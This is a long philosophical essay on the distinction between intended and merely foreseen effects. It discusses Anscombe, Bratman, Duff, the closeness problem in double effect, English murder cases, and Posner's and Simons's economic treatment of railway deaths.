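In a 1958 article on the moral philosophy of her time, Anscombe rejected Sidgwick's definition of intention as plainly wrong, but her main target was the moral claim behind it, that a person is equally responsible for a foreseen effect whether or not he intends it. She imagined a man who supports a child and must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, which would end his support. It would be bad of him to stop supporting the child deliberately. If he is just as responsible when the support stops because he is in prison, he has to weigh that evil against the disgraceful act, and may well conclude that he should do the act. Anscombe thought that anyone who reasons this way will end up considering only consequences, and will no longer regard any kind of act as ruled out in itself.

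Anscombe believed that some acts, such as killing the innocent, are wrong whatever the consequences. *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe* connects the importance she gave to the distinction with these absolute prohibitions and with her views on virtue and vice. Such prohibitions need the distinction because an absolute rule against causing any foreseen death could be impossible to obey. A commander may know that some civilians will die whichever way he moves his troops, but he can always obey a rule against killing civilians as an end or a means.

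The philosopher Thomas Baldwin replied in 1979 that Anscombe was wrong to blame Sidgwick. Bentham and Austin had linked foresight to intention long before Sidgwick, and Baldwin saw nothing specifically utilitarian in the idea. His reply weakens Anscombe's historical claim that Sidgwick's definition marked the break between the older utilitarians and their successors, but it does not show that the definition is right.

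Baldwin also noticed a more important assumption in the argument, that people are never responsible for what they do not intend, negligence aside. If foresight proves intention, and people are responsible for whatever they intend, then they are responsible for whatever they foresee. But someone who does not share Baldwin's identified assumption can accept that conclusion without thinking that foresight proves intention. He can say that the aircraft bomber is fully responsible for deaths he did not intend. So Sidgwick's point about responsibility does not by itself establish his definition.

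### Anscombe's question

Anscombe had set out her own account a year earlier in *Intention* (1957). Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, describes the book as an account of what it is to do something on purpose. Her central idea was that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. Someone who answers "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question, while answering "for no particular reason" accepts it without giving a reason.

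Not every explanation gives a reason in this sense. If you ask Duff why he squashed your cake, he might answer that he did not see it on the chair, or that Jane pushed him. Both answers explain why the cake was squashed, but neither gives any point he saw in squashing it.

The question can also show which descriptions of an action are intentional. If someone had asked Pearl Hyam why she was lighting the petrol, she could have said that she was setting fire to the house. If asked why she was doing that, she could have said that it was to frighten Mrs Booth, who lived there, and that she wanted to frighten her to make her leave town. Each answer gives a reason for the step before it and also describes what Hyam was doing. Duff points out that "making work for the fire brigade" is an equally true description, but it would not appear among her answers.

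For Anscombe, calling an action intentional does not mean that some extra feature accompanied it, such as an inner act of intending. Duff supports her with the example of a passer-by who picks up an old man's dropped shopping without deliberating, yet intends to pick it up. Even if the words "I will do it" go through her mind, they may be an idle thought. To find out what she intends, we have to ask what she is acting for.

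Anscombe applied her account to a man whose job is to pump water into a house. He learns that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping, only because he wants to do his usual job and collect his pay. If that is really his reason, she held, he does not intentionally supply the house with poisoned water, even though he knows he is supplying it. But if a poisoner is paying him to deliver the poison, he does intend to deliver it, because that is his means of earning the money. He cannot avoid having that intention by telling himself that he is only thinking about his wages.

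If asked the same question, the terror bomber can say what purpose killing civilians serves. The factory bomber can say only that he cannot destroy the factory without killing them. That explains why he accepts their deaths, but it doesn't identify any purpose for them.

### Intentions as parts of plans

Bratman thought Anscombe had started in the wrong place, and *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) begins instead with intentions for the future, because their role in planning shows how intentions differ from desires. He could reasonably want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, while knowing he did not have time for both. But it would be irrational for him to *intend* both, because intentions are meant to fit together into a plan that he can carry out.

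On his account, an intention normally does three things. It calls for further planning, since someone who intends to reach a running track by nine has to work out how to get there. It also rules out conflicting plans, such as meeting a friend across town at nine. When the time comes, it guides her efforts, so she watches for the right turning and changes her route if a road is closed.

Bratman later used these roles to compare the two pilots. In his version, which The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces from a 1987 book, the terror bomber attacks a school and the factory bomber attacks a munitions plant next to a school, so the victims in both cases are children. The factory bomber has worried about the children's deaths and decided that destroying the plant outweighs them.

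Because the terror bomber intends to kill the children, he has to find out when they will be in the school and which bombs will kill them. The factory bomber has to work out how to destroy the plant, but not how to kill the children. If his bombs would flatten the plant and leave the school standing, he would have no reason to look for heavier ones.

Now suppose each pilot is also considering a troop movement, and learns that it would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. The terror bomber has to choose between this movement and his bombing plan. The factory bomber can do both, and has an extra reason to order the movement if he cares about the children. His expectation that they will die does limit his other plans, since he cannot sensibly plan to rescue them the following week. But this limit depends only on his belief and disappears if he learns that the children have left. The terror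 bomber's intention, by contrast, gives him a reason to stop them from leaving.

The pilots would also behave differently in the air. If they heard on the radio that the children had moved to another building, the terror bomber would change course to follow them. The factory bomber would keep flying towards the plant, because he has no need to keep track of the children.

This last role is a less reliable sign of intention than it may appear. Bratman noted that a runner might track the wear on her shoes to estimate how far she had run, without intending to wear them out. The factory bomber might likewise use smoke from the burning school to correct his aim at the plant. Ignoring an outcome suggests that he does not intend it, but he may track an outcome for other reasons.

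In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci objects that the standard example leaves too much open, including what is in the pilots' minds. We can use Bratman's roles to work out what we would need to know. If a pilot claims to be attacking a munitions plant but would follow the children to a new school, he has misdescribed his plan. The roles are less helpful in deciding exactly what the terror bomber intends, because he needs the civilians only to *appear* dead, an argument McMahan attributes to Jonathan Bennett.

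### Would the action have failed?

One rough test of whether an agent intends an outcome is whether the plan would still work without it. In Duff's more exact version, the agent intends an expected effect if the action would be at least a partial failure without it. Otherwise, the effect is only a side effect.

Duff applied this test to Barrett, who set off a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape. The explosion killed twelve people who lived nearby, and the court considered him guilty of murder because he must have known that deaths were likely. His action would have failed if the wall had stayed up, but if it had fallen without killing anyone, he would have achieved everything he was trying to do.

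Duff also used the test to separate intention from desire. A tutor fails a student, Pat, knowing that it will hurt her. He is pleased at the prospect because she has annoyed him all term, but he insists that he is failing her only because her essay deserves it. If Pat shrugs off the result, he may be disappointed, but he has still marked the essay correctly. On Duff's test, he intended to hurt her only if he would regard his marking as a failure if it did not hurt her.

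Sidgwick would have been suspicious of this tutor, because he thought that a person who wants both ends an action serves cannot simply resolve to act for one and not the other. The tutor may indeed be unable to choose which desire to act on, but his reason for failing Pat does not depend on such a choice. If he would have failed a likeable student for the same essay, and would have passed Pat for a better one, that is good evidence that he acted on the quality of the essay. Duff admitted that the tutor might be lying or deceiving himself, but argued that he could be telling the truth, which would be impossible if wanting and expecting an outcome were enough for intending it.

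The test rests on an account of what it means to act for a reason. In Duff's view, a person intends a result if he acts as he does *because* he wants it and believes his action might bring it about. Normally, this means he would not act that way without the desire and the belief, and would switch to another method if he thought it would work much better.

Some apparent exceptions disappear when we describe the intention more fully. A man returns a wallet he found, hoping for a reward, but would have returned it anyway because it is not his. The reward therefore seems to have made no difference. Duff replied that the man wants to get the reward *or* to return lost property, and would keep the wallet if he thought that returning it would do neither. It matters that the test includes partial failure because, if there is no reward, the man has still done what he thought right but has failed in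 one of his aims.

The test is harder to apply to the parts of a skilled movement. Bratman described a basketball player who knows that his jump shot involves stopping on his left foot. If he doesn't stop on that foot, he won't have made the shot, so a strict reading of the test implies that he intends to stop on it. Bratman thought the player might intend only to shoot, and do the footwork out of training. If Bratman is right, someone can know that a movement is necessary to his action without intending it.

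### Intending and doing intentionally

Lord Cross, one of the judges in *Hyam*, considered a man who plants a bomb in a crowded street, knowing that it will probably injure people but not caring whether it does. He thought an ordinary person would say that the man did not injure them unintentionally. If so, the man injured them intentionally, but Lord Cross suspected that it was a mistake to conclude from this that he intended to injure them. Duff reports that Lord Cross accepted that a logician might find "two different shades of meaning" in the word "intentionally".

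That last step relies on what Bratman called the Simple View, the claim that people who do something intentionally must intend to do it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had already rejected this view in 1976. In one of his examples, a sniper fires at an enemy soldier, knowing that the shot will alert the enemy to his presence. Harman thought the sniper alerts them intentionally, because he realises what he is doing and has decided that the shot is worth the risk. But he does not *intend* to alert them, and would be delighted if nobody heard.

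A defender of the Simple View could reply that the sniper does intend to alert the enemy, or that he alerts them knowingly but not intentionally. Harman also argued more generally from the claim that people intend only what they believe they will do. If that is right, a marksman who doubts that he can hit a distant target doesn't intend to hit it, even though he may hit it intentionally. Bratman doubted that intending requires this belief. He said he might intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home while knowing that he could easily forget once he was on his bicycle.

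Bratman's own argument avoids both difficulties. In it, a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target with a missile in each. He can't hit both targets, because the games are linked and both machines shut down if he is about to do so. He knows this, but he also knows that each target is hard to hit, so he tries for both. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of being on target. If he plays one game, he has a 10 per cent chance of a hit. If he plays both, he has an 18 per cent chance of hitting exactly one target and only a 1 per cent chance of shutting down the machines, so trying for both is clearly sensible.

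He was trying to hit the first target and did so through skill, so he hit it intentionally. On the Simple View, he must therefore have intended to hit it. But his attitude to the second target was the same, so he must have intended to hit that one too. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he could not carry out together, which is irrational. Since he was not irrational, Bratman concluded that the Simple View is false.

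A defender of the Simple View could reply that the player intended only to hit one target or the other. In Bentham's terms, if Tyrrel meant to shoot the king in either the hand or the leg, but not both, each injury was "disjunctively" intentional. Bratman accepted that this might describe what the player *intends*. But the Simple View also has to explain what he *does* intentionally, and it is too weak to say that he intentionally hits one target or the other. He aims separately at each target, unlike someone who fires a single shot towards two targets, hoping to hit either. He adjusts his aim at each by watching it, and stops when he sees that he has hit it.

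Bratman separated what people intend from what they do intentionally, then applied the distinction to side effects. Suppose a woman runs a marathon in shoes that are a family heirloom, knowing that she will wear them down and thinking about this as she runs. Bratman would say that she wears them down intentionally. But she does not intend to, because she isn't looking for ways of wearing them down and would not run further if they were holding up well.

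Bratman explained the difference between intending something and doing it intentionally by the purposes the two ideas serve. When we ask what someone intends, we usually want to explain or predict her behaviour, so it would be misleading to attribute an intention that had no influence on her planning. When we ask what she did intentionally, we often also want to know what she must answer for. Bratman quoted Sidgwick's remark about responsibility here, and thought it helped to explain why we say that the runner wears down her shoes intentionally, but it gives no reason to say that she intends to wear them down.

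Not every foreseen effect seems intentional, even in this wider sense. If a man crosses a snowy lawn, knowing that he will leave footprints, it is odd to say that he marks the snow intentionally. Some philosophers think this is true but not worth saying, just as it would be true but misleading to say that a colleague who never drinks is sober today. Duff thought it was false unless there was some reason for or against marking the snow, such as a request to leave the lawn untouched. Whoever made that request could fairly ask the man why he had marked the snow, and he would have marked it intentionally.

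For Duff, then, people intentionally bring about both the effects they act for and those they foresee and have reason to avoid. This also solves Lord Bridge's puzzle about the fugitive on the plane to Manchester. If he takes the first available plane, he does not intend to go to Manchester. But he dislikes the place, which gives him a reason not to go, so he does go there intentionally.

Anscombe counted fewer acts as intentional than Duff or Bratman did. In her example, a man pumping water knows that it is poisoned and has an excellent reason to stop, but she denied that he supplies poisoned water *intentionally*. Duff would say that he does, because anyone could demand that he justify it. They disagree because Anscombe used the question "Why?" to ask what the man was acting for, while Duff also used it to call him to account. Duff's view seems closer to ordinary usage, although Joshua Knobe's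 later experiments complicate that comparison.

A philosopher who accepts Duff's or Bratman's distinction can say that the factory bomber kills the children intentionally without intending to kill them. He doesn't kill them by accident, and he must answer for their deaths, but killing them is not part of his plan. A legislature could use the same distinction in defining crimes, but, as Duff pointed out, the distinction doesn't determine whether murder should require an intention to kill or only intentional killing.

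### How much of the broad view survives?

A supporter of the broad view can accept nearly everything Bratman says about planning. Sidgwick was recommending a definition for moral and legal discussion, and he knew it was wider than ordinary usage. His successors could use "purpose" for the state of mind that guides planning, and "intention" for everything a person knowingly chooses to bring about. But they would still need the distinction between the two pilots to explain or predict what either would do next, because Sidgwick's definition is too wide for that.

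They can also point out that the video games don't involve side effects. The player wants to hit each target, and he is far from certain of hitting either. His case shows that people can do something intentionally without intending it, but not that they fail to intend what they are certain they will cause. Bratman relies on the roles that intentions play in planning, and on examples like the marathon runner, to show that. Someone could accept his argument against the Simple View and still believe that the factory bomber intends to kill the children.

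The best reason for believing this is that the factory bomber decided on the whole course of action. He considered the children's deaths, weighed them against the military advantage, and chose to bomb the plant anyway. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued on similar grounds that what a person intends includes the effects he knows will accompany his aim. If a rational man acts to bring about one thing, and believes that by doing so he will bring about another as well, he acts to bring about both together. When Tyrrel shoots at the stag, knowing that he will also kill the king, he intends to bring about the two deaths together. Chisholm concluded only that the king's death is part of what Tyrrel intends, not that Tyrrel intends it by itself.

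Duff objected that this suggests Tyrrel is shooting partly in order to kill the king. He would describe Tyrrel as intending to kill the stag *despite* the fact that he will kill the king. This wording includes the king's death in an account of what Tyrrel chose, as Chisholm wanted, while making clear that the death was a reason against shooting.

Some theories of intention make the broad view harder to avoid. *Intended and Foreseen Unavoidable Consequences* (2018) discusses philosophers who think an intention is a special kind of belief. On their account, a baker who intends to make a loaf believes that she will make one as a result of that very belief. But the factory bomber can have the same kind of belief about killing the children, since he knows that his decision to bomb the plant will lead to their deaths. Critics say this theory cannot explain the difference between the two pilots.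 A supporter of the broad view could reply that both pilots intend the deaths but only the terror bomber aims at them.

A more recent paper, *Contrastive Intentions*, argues that people always intend an action *rather than* some alternative, and never simply intend it. It sounds wrong to say that the factory bomber intends to kill the children. It sounds more acceptable to say that he intends to kill them rather than leave the plant standing, because those were the options he was choosing between. He certainly does not intend to kill them rather than destroy the plant without hurting anyone. If this is right, we cannot say whether he intends the deaths without specifying the alternative.

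## How closely must an effect be tied to a plan to count as intended?

The narrow view depends on what an agent's means include. The terror bomber is supposed to be its clear case of someone who intends to kill. But Jonathan Bennett pointed out in 1981 that the bomber does not strictly need the civilians dead. He needs the enemy to believe, until the war ends, that they are dead. If they got up unharmed the day after the surrender, his plan would still have worked. So on Duff's test he does not intend their deaths.

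Bennett also described a case in which the same reasoning looks sensible. A politician disrupts a trade union so that it cannot call a strike in December. He is sure that the union will never recover, but he would have done the same if he had expected it to recover in January. He seems to intend the disruption in December and only foresee the permanent collapse. Death can be divided in the same way, into the body's stopping and its never starting again. The bomber needs only the stopping, so by the same reasoning he intends only that. Bennett thought this result was absurd, and he concluded that the idea of intending something as a means was too unreliable to use in basic moral thinking.

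Philosophers call this the closeness problem. If agents can describe their means this finely, hardly anyone who harms another person intends the harm, and a principle that is stricter about intended harm rules out almost nothing. McMahan (1994) writes in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that double effect then becomes "limitlessly permissive". An agent can leave the victim's identity out of the plan as easily as his death. *Plans and their Accomplishment* discusses someone who sets out to kill the first mammal he sees in a zoo, which happens to be a human being, and says he meant to kill only a mammal. The paper argues that such cases do not refute double effect, because everyone can see that the excuse is sophistry. That may be enough to reject the excuse, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

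In *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, FitzPatrick (2006) replies that Bennett's bomber leaves out how he plans to make the civilians look dead. The bomber has no bombs that only stun people, so he plans to do it by killing them. But FitzPatrick admits that a cleverer bomber could answer that his means is hitting people with bombs hard enough to make them look dead, and that their deaths are a side effect.

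Gilbert Harman suggested a different limit, under which a bomber who has never distinguished death from apparent death intends to kill. This probably covers most real bombers. But it would exempt a more reflective bomber merely because he had thought of the distinction, which is hardly a reason to judge him differently.

### The explorers and the surgeon

Foot (1967) had already raised the problem in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, with a story about cave explorers. They let a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the mouth of the cave, trapping the others behind him as floodwater rises. They have a stick of dynamite. Suppose they use it to clear the exit, then say that they foresaw his death but did not intend it, because they wanted "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought that supporters of double effect would rightly reject this defence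 but would have considerable difficulty saying where to draw the line.

She was replying to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had discussed craniotomy. In some obstructed labours, a surgeon could save the woman only by crushing the skull of the child stuck in the birth canal. Catholic moralists who relied on double effect condemned this as directly intended killing, yet they allowed a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, although this killed the fetus just as surely. Hart objected that the child's death in a craniotomy is not strictly a means to saving the mother, because the surgeon can remove the child due to its smaller head, not its death. By the moralists' own distinction, the death should be a side effect in both operations.

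Foot conceded that Hart's reading fitted the moralists' language, but thought it made nonsense of their doctrine. She rejected it because crushing the skull and killing the child may be a single event under two descriptions, in which case the surgeon cannot aim at one and not the other, or they may be two events that are "much too close" to separate. She asked what the criterion of closeness could be, but set the difficulty aside.

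The first reason implies too much if it means that a person who intends an action must intend everything the action amounts to. In another of Foot's examples, the driver of a runaway tram steers away from five men and onto a track where he will kill one. On a widely held theory of action, steering the tram and killing the man are the same act. FitzPatrick points out that if this were enough to make the death intended, the contrast between the driver and the explorers would disappear.

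### What "too close" might mean

Certainty is the simplest criterion, but it makes the narrow view equivalent to the broad one. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, notes that a better criterion has been hard to find.

A stricter criterion would be that people intend whatever the success of their plan logically entails. This works well for someone who hides a corpse and must therefore also intend to prevent its burial, because a burial would mean that somebody had found it. Duff imagined a man who beheads someone to test his new guillotine and insists that he did not intend to kill her. But Duff thought it was clearer that this man intends to kill than that beheading logically entails death. The criterion also does not count the child's death in a craniotomy as intended, since supposing that a child survives with a crushed skull is not contradictory.

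Duff then considered effects that nothing could prevent once the plan succeeds. If a driver deliberately knocks a policeman off his car into oncoming traffic, he surely cannot succeed without seriously injuring the man. Duff was uncertain about this test, and it seems to have the same fault as the certainty test. If a family is sheltering against the factory wall, it may be just as impossible for them to survive the factory's destruction, though the pilot has no use for their deaths.

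### Causing a death and constituting it

FitzPatrick proposed that an effect is too close to count as unintended if what the agent intends constitutes it, but not if what he intends merely causes it. The tram's change of track causes a man's death further down the line, so the driver can aim at changing track without aiming at the death. But when the explorers blow a man to bits, his death consists in his being blown to bits. FitzPatrick compared them to someone who cannot aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target. He said the same of the crushed skull, and of civilians whom a bomb hits hard enough to make them look dead. But when a surgeon removes a cancerous womb, the death of the fetus is a separate event, so the surgeon need not intend it.

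This sorts the standard cases as many people would, but it makes intention depend on how quickly the victim dies. FitzPatrick described a woman who cuts an attacker to distract him while she escapes, foreseeing that he will bleed to death the next day. He thought that she need not intend the death, since the cutting and the dying are separate events. That is plausible, but the same reasoning would apply to explorers who hacked the man out of the gap and left him to bleed to death overnight, and to a terror bomber whose gas made civilians collapse at once and killed them a week later. FitzPatrick accepted that his account has grey areas, and replied that dusk does not stop us from telling day from night. But the bomber with the slow gas isn't in a grey area, because the account clearly implies that he need not intend to kill anyone.

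In other cases the account seems to count too much as intended. Suppose a pilot flattens a whole district to kill one militant hiding there. FitzPatrick held that destroying an area constitutes destroying the people in it, so the pilot cannot aim at one without aiming at the other. But killing the civilians does not serve the pilot's purpose, and he would have dropped the same bomb if they had all left. FitzPatrick said that this pilot acts despite the harm, while the terror bomber seeks it out. To a supporter of the narrow view, that is a good reason to call the harm a side effect. Duff tentatively suggested something similar about the man who blows up an aircraft for the insurance, because destroying a plane includes destroying its contents. This would allow the man to be convicted of intending to kill, even though the passengers' deaths do nothing for his plan.

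Rules and conventions cause a further difficulty. A university's rules may make a student who gets an F ineligible for financial aid. The grade constitutes the ineligibility, so on FitzPatrick's account a teacher who knows the rule and gives a student a deserved F would intend to take away the student's aid. FitzPatrick was willing to consider accepting this, but preferred to limit his account to natural relations. The teacher can say that the university made the rule, but the explorers cannot blame anyone else for the fact that dynamite kills people.

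### Intending to involve the victim

Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by changing what the agent has to intend. His *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) defended a version of double effect that counts against any choice to affect someone deliberately where this will harm them, even if the agent does not intend the harm. Such an agent furthers his purpose "precisely by way of their being so involved" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*). It therefore no longer helps Bennett's bomber to say that he needs the civilians only to appear dead, because he still needs to do something to them that he knows will kill them. The explorers likewise need to do something to the man in their way, but the factory bomber does not need to affect the people next door. Quinn thought that agents who involve their victims in this way wrongly presume that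 other people are available for their purposes.

Bennett objected that a hospital also involves its patients when it isolates them to protect the staff, knowing that it will be too late to save them by the time protective masks arrive. FitzPatrick defended Quinn against this objection because the patients die of their disease, not their isolation. But he thought other cases showed real faults in Quinn's principle. The woman who cuts her attacker uses the injury to get away, so the principle counts against her. She has to rely on some other justification, such as the attacker's loss of his usual rights.

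Quinn's principle also appears too lenient toward some bombers. A pilot plans to bomb a city whose inhabitants have left without their government's knowledge, so that the government will believe they are dead. At the last minute he learns that they have come back, and he bombs the city anyway. Their presence adds nothing to his plan, so he does not use them in Quinn's sense. FitzPatrick thought that the pilot belonged with ordinary terror bombers, and that only some notion of closeness could justify classing the pilot with them.

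If Quinn's principle is right, it can explain why the explorers act wrongly, but it does not settle whether they intend the man's death. A jury therefore cannot use it to decide whether a defendant intended to kill.

### Accepting the narrow description

Some supporters of the narrow view accept that the surgeon does not intend to kill. Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001), in *"Direct" and "Indirect"*, argue that what people intend depends on the proposal they adopt when they deliberate, not on what an observer sees them do. A farmer castrates his calves to make them fat and manageable, knowing that this will also make them sterile. If sterility is no part of his reason, it is a side effect, even though a farmer who wanted sterile calves would do the same thing. Similarly, the surgeon's proposal in the craniotomy is to change the dimensions of the child's head so that the child can leave the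 birth canal. The surgeon would follow the same procedure if the child had already died, and the death contributes nothing to saving the mother.

The theologian Jean Porter objected that people could then describe any intention in terms of whatever good they were seeking. Finnis and colleagues replied that agents cannot choose a description afterwards. If adult children decide to hasten a parent's death before medical bills consume their inheritance, they intend that death, whatever they tell themselves, because they chose it as their way of keeping the money. This reply does limit how agents can describe their intentions, but it does not seem to rule out the explorers' description. If they decide to clear the exit by breaking up the body that is blocking it, the man's death contributes as little to their proposal as the child's death does to the surgeon's. A terror bomber who had really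 planned only for apparent deaths could likewise argue that the actual deaths contributed nothing to his plan.

These verdicts are less alarming if intention is not the only ground for condemning someone. Finnis and his co-authors say that the aircraft bomber does not intend the passengers' deaths, but that his willingness to cause them is still gravely wrong. They also leave open whether a craniotomy is unfair to the child. A criminal court has less freedom to condemn on other grounds. If murder requires an intention to kill or seriously injure, and the law defines intention this narrowly, the explorers might not be guilty of murder even if they have no other defence.

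### Why lawyers turn to oblique intention

*Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest form of the problem may be a dilemma built from two earlier versions, and that nobody has solved it. Courts have to decide cases while philosophers still disagree, and oblique intention gives them a practical way to do so. The explorers are virtually certain that the dynamite will kill the man, whether they describe their plan as killing him, breaking up his body or clearing the exit, so the exact description matters much less. Duff reached a similar result without saying that such people intend to kill. He thought that killing *intentionally*, in his wider sense, should be enough for murder.

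The drawback is that some true side effects count as intended. For example, the surgeon who removes a cancerous womb and the tram driver would both intend to kill. A lawyer can accept this and look for a justification, as two judges did in the conjoined twins case. But a supporter of double effect cannot, because the principle relies on the distinction that oblique intention removes.

Virtual certainty does not remove the problem from every murder case either. If the explorers' dynamite is damp and may not go off, the man's death is not virtually certain, so the *Woollin* test has the same gap as it has for an unreliable aircraft bomb. A court would again have to ask whether killing the man was part of the explorers' plan.

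The problem also arises with crimes that require an aim. Steane, an actor, broadcast for the Germans, and Duff asked whether assisting the enemy was a separate effect of the broadcasts or whether making them was itself assistance. If assisting means improving the enemy's chances, Steane could say that this was a side effect, since he would have made the broadcasts even if he had expected them to hinder the German war effort. If it means following the enemy's instructions to do something they hope will benefit them, he intended to assist them.

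Duff thought that courts could not settle such questions by studying the meaning of words. In *Hills v Ellis*, Hills interfered with an arrest because he believed the police officer had the wrong person. He admitted that he intended to impede the arrest, but said he meant to help the officer in his general duty of investigating offences, not to obstruct him. The court refused to separate impeding a lawful arrest from obstructing the officer, and held that Hills was guilty. In Duff's view, the judges had really decided that a police officer acting lawfully, not a bystander, should judge what the officer's duty requires.

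## Why did Posner separate awareness from intent?

The narrow view also has a defence that draws little on the philosophy of action. Richard Posner, an American federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, wanted to explain why the state punishes some harms as crimes and leaves others to lawsuits. In *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law* (1985), he warned that confusing intent with awareness could lead someone to conclude that the managers of a railway are murderers.

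A railway's managers can predict fairly confidently how many people their trains will kill at level crossings this year. But they gain nothing from the deaths, only from saving the money it would take to prevent them, and the benefit of that saving to society and the railway may outweigh the harm. Posner concluded that criminal intent means investing resources in bringing about something forbidden.

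### What intent is for

The article's main claim is that most criminal law doctrines can be explained as if they were designed to promote economic efficiency. If a man wants his neighbour's car, it is more efficient to make him pay the neighbour's price than to let him take it. Theft moves the car without creating any wealth, and it leads thieves to spend money on stealing and owners to spend money on locks. Posner called this a "pure coercive transfer", meaning a forced transfer that is not a by-product of anything productive. An inventor may also make other people poorer without their consent, but the invention creates wealth.

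Most offenders could not pay damages large enough to deter them, so the state has to use prison. Because prison is expensive, the state needs a way to decide which cases warrant it. Posner thought courts use intent to identify pure coercive transfers, estimate how likely an offender is to be caught and convicted, and decide whether criminal punishment is a worthwhile way to control the conduct.

Posner illustrated the search for coercive transfers with a man who leaves a restaurant with someone else's umbrella. The man's movements look the same whether he is stealing it or has made a mistake, so only his state of mind distinguishes the two. Posner admitted that this was "not an entirely satisfactory explanation". Unless the man confesses, a court has to infer his state of mind from what he did, and it could use the same evidence to identify the coercive transfer directly. Posner suggested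 that "criminal intent" may just be the layman's name for such a transfer. If so, the economic account can't explain what intention is, because a court would have to classify the conduct before it could say whether there was intention.

The umbrella example also does not help explain why foreseeing a death is different from intending it. The thief is guilty because he *knows* that the umbrella is not his. Knowing a fact about the thing he takes is different from foreseeing what will follow from his act, so the example does not contradict the warning about awareness.

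The chance of catching the offender helps explain why murder is divided into degrees. Someone who plans a killing, for instance by poison, is more likely to succeed than someone who kills in a rage, and is harder to catch. A longer sentence can make up for the lower chance of conviction. Suppose the courts convict half of those who plan a murder and four-fifths of those who kill on impulse. A 32-year sentence for planned murder then deters as much on average as a 20-year sentence for impulsive killing, since each works out at 16 years per killer. Posner was less impressed by the argument that impulsive killers deserve shorter sentences because they are harder to deter. If 20 years would deter nearly all contract killers, but it took 30 to deter impulsive ones equally well, the extra ten years might still be worthwhile.

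Whether punishment is worthwhile depends partly on whether the threat of it can change what people do. The threat cannot deter a man who kills a child because he insanely believes the child is a gerbil, so Posner preferred to confine such a man without branding him a criminal. Punishment can also deter too much. The only way drivers can be certain of never negligently hitting another car is to stop driving, and severe penalties for accidents would lead people to avoid useful activities.

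Knowing that an outcome will follow often serves these purposes as well as aiming at it does. The aircraft bomber, for example, is committing fraud, which is a coercive transfer, and the threat of prison might deter him without discouraging anything useful. On economic grounds, he therefore seems to belong in the same category as murderers, although he gains no more from the crew's deaths than the railway managers gain from deaths at crossings. The managers would respond to threats too, but the threat of a murder conviction might make them stop running trains.

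### Testing the railway example

Even if the managers are plainly not murderers, they may still intend the deaths. A woman who shoots an attacker dead because she has no other way to save her life may well intend to kill him, but she has a defence. Someone who holds the broad view could likewise say that the managers intend the deaths but that running a railway justifies them.

The managers differ from a typical murderer in several ways. They gain nothing from the deaths, their activity is worthwhile, and their knowledge is only statistical, because they do not expect any particular run to kill anyone. The example does not show which difference matters, so it helps to vary them separately.

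Suppose a railroad manager buys shares in a local undertaker's business. He now profits a little from every death, but he does not become a murderer by running the same trains with the same precautions. He does become one if he takes down a crossing gate *in order to* increase the undertaker's trade, even though he still cannot say who will die or when. So profiting from a death is not enough for intending it, but someone who aims at a death intends it even if he can predict it only statistically.

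Posner would use the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 negligence case, to decide whether the railway's activity is justified. The formula requires a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the loss, L. Suppose a gate costs $200,000 a year and would remove a 1 per cent annual chance of a death, which we value at $10 million. The expected loss, PL, is $100,000, so the railway is not negligent if it leaves out the gate. With a thousand such crossings, its managers can expect about ten deaths a year, and they know they could prevent these deaths for $200 million a year. At a busier crossing, where the annual chance of a death is 5 per cent, PL is $500,000. Leaving out the gate there would be negligent, though negligence is a much less serious wrong than murder.

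Suppose the owner of a bottling company discovers that a batch of 10,000 bottles is contaminated. Each bottle has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing whoever drinks it, and he sells them all to avoid paying a dollar each to destroy them. Like the railway managers, he expects about ten deaths, gains nothing from the deaths and cannot tell which sales will be fatal. But many people would call him a murderer, because he has no good reason for imposing the risk. On the same valuation of a life, the expected loss from each bottle is $10,000, which he could have avoided for one dollar.

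Posner could justify punishing the owner without claiming that the owner intends to kill. He argued that there is a case for criminal liability whenever the burden of taking precautions is low relative to the expected loss and the potential loss is high, as when someone drives with extreme carelessness. He also noted that a high degree of recklessness is enough for second-degree murder. Much of the difference between the railway managers and a murderer therefore seems to come from the value of their activities, which is separate from what they intend.

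### Why more trains do not make a worse manager

Kenneth Simons, an American scholar of tort and criminal law, examined why the managers don't kill knowingly even if they are practically certain that someone will die. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), he argued, broadly, that adding together many risky acts can make harm practically certain without making the person who does them more culpable.

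Two railways might take the same precautions, so that each run has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. The smaller company makes 10,000 runs a year and has about a 1 per cent chance of causing a death. The larger one makes ten million runs and is almost sure to cause several. If being certain of a death were enough for murder, only the larger railway's managers would be murderers. The larger company could also spare its managers that guilt by splitting into a thousand smaller ones, although just as many people would die.

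The Hand formula gives the same result for both companies. A thousand times as many runs will produce a thousand times as many expected deaths, but taking the same precautions on every run will also cost a thousand times as much. If the precautions cost more than the expected harm (B > PL) on one run, they still do on ten million. In practice, a larger railway may be able to spread the cost of a safety system over more trains, in which case its managers ought to buy the system. The reason to expect more care from them is the lower cost per train, not their greater certainty that someone will die.

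Statistical knowledge depends on how we divide up what people do. A manager who signs the annual timetable arguably performs a single act, and is practically certain that this act will lead to a death. But signing the timetable only sets the separate runs going, and adds no danger beyond theirs. If each run is justified, it is hard to see how authorising them all together could be a much more serious wrong than authorising them one at a time.

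This reasoning does not excuse the bottling company's owner. Selling even one of his bottles to save a dollar would be grossly reckless, and he commits that wrong thousands of times.

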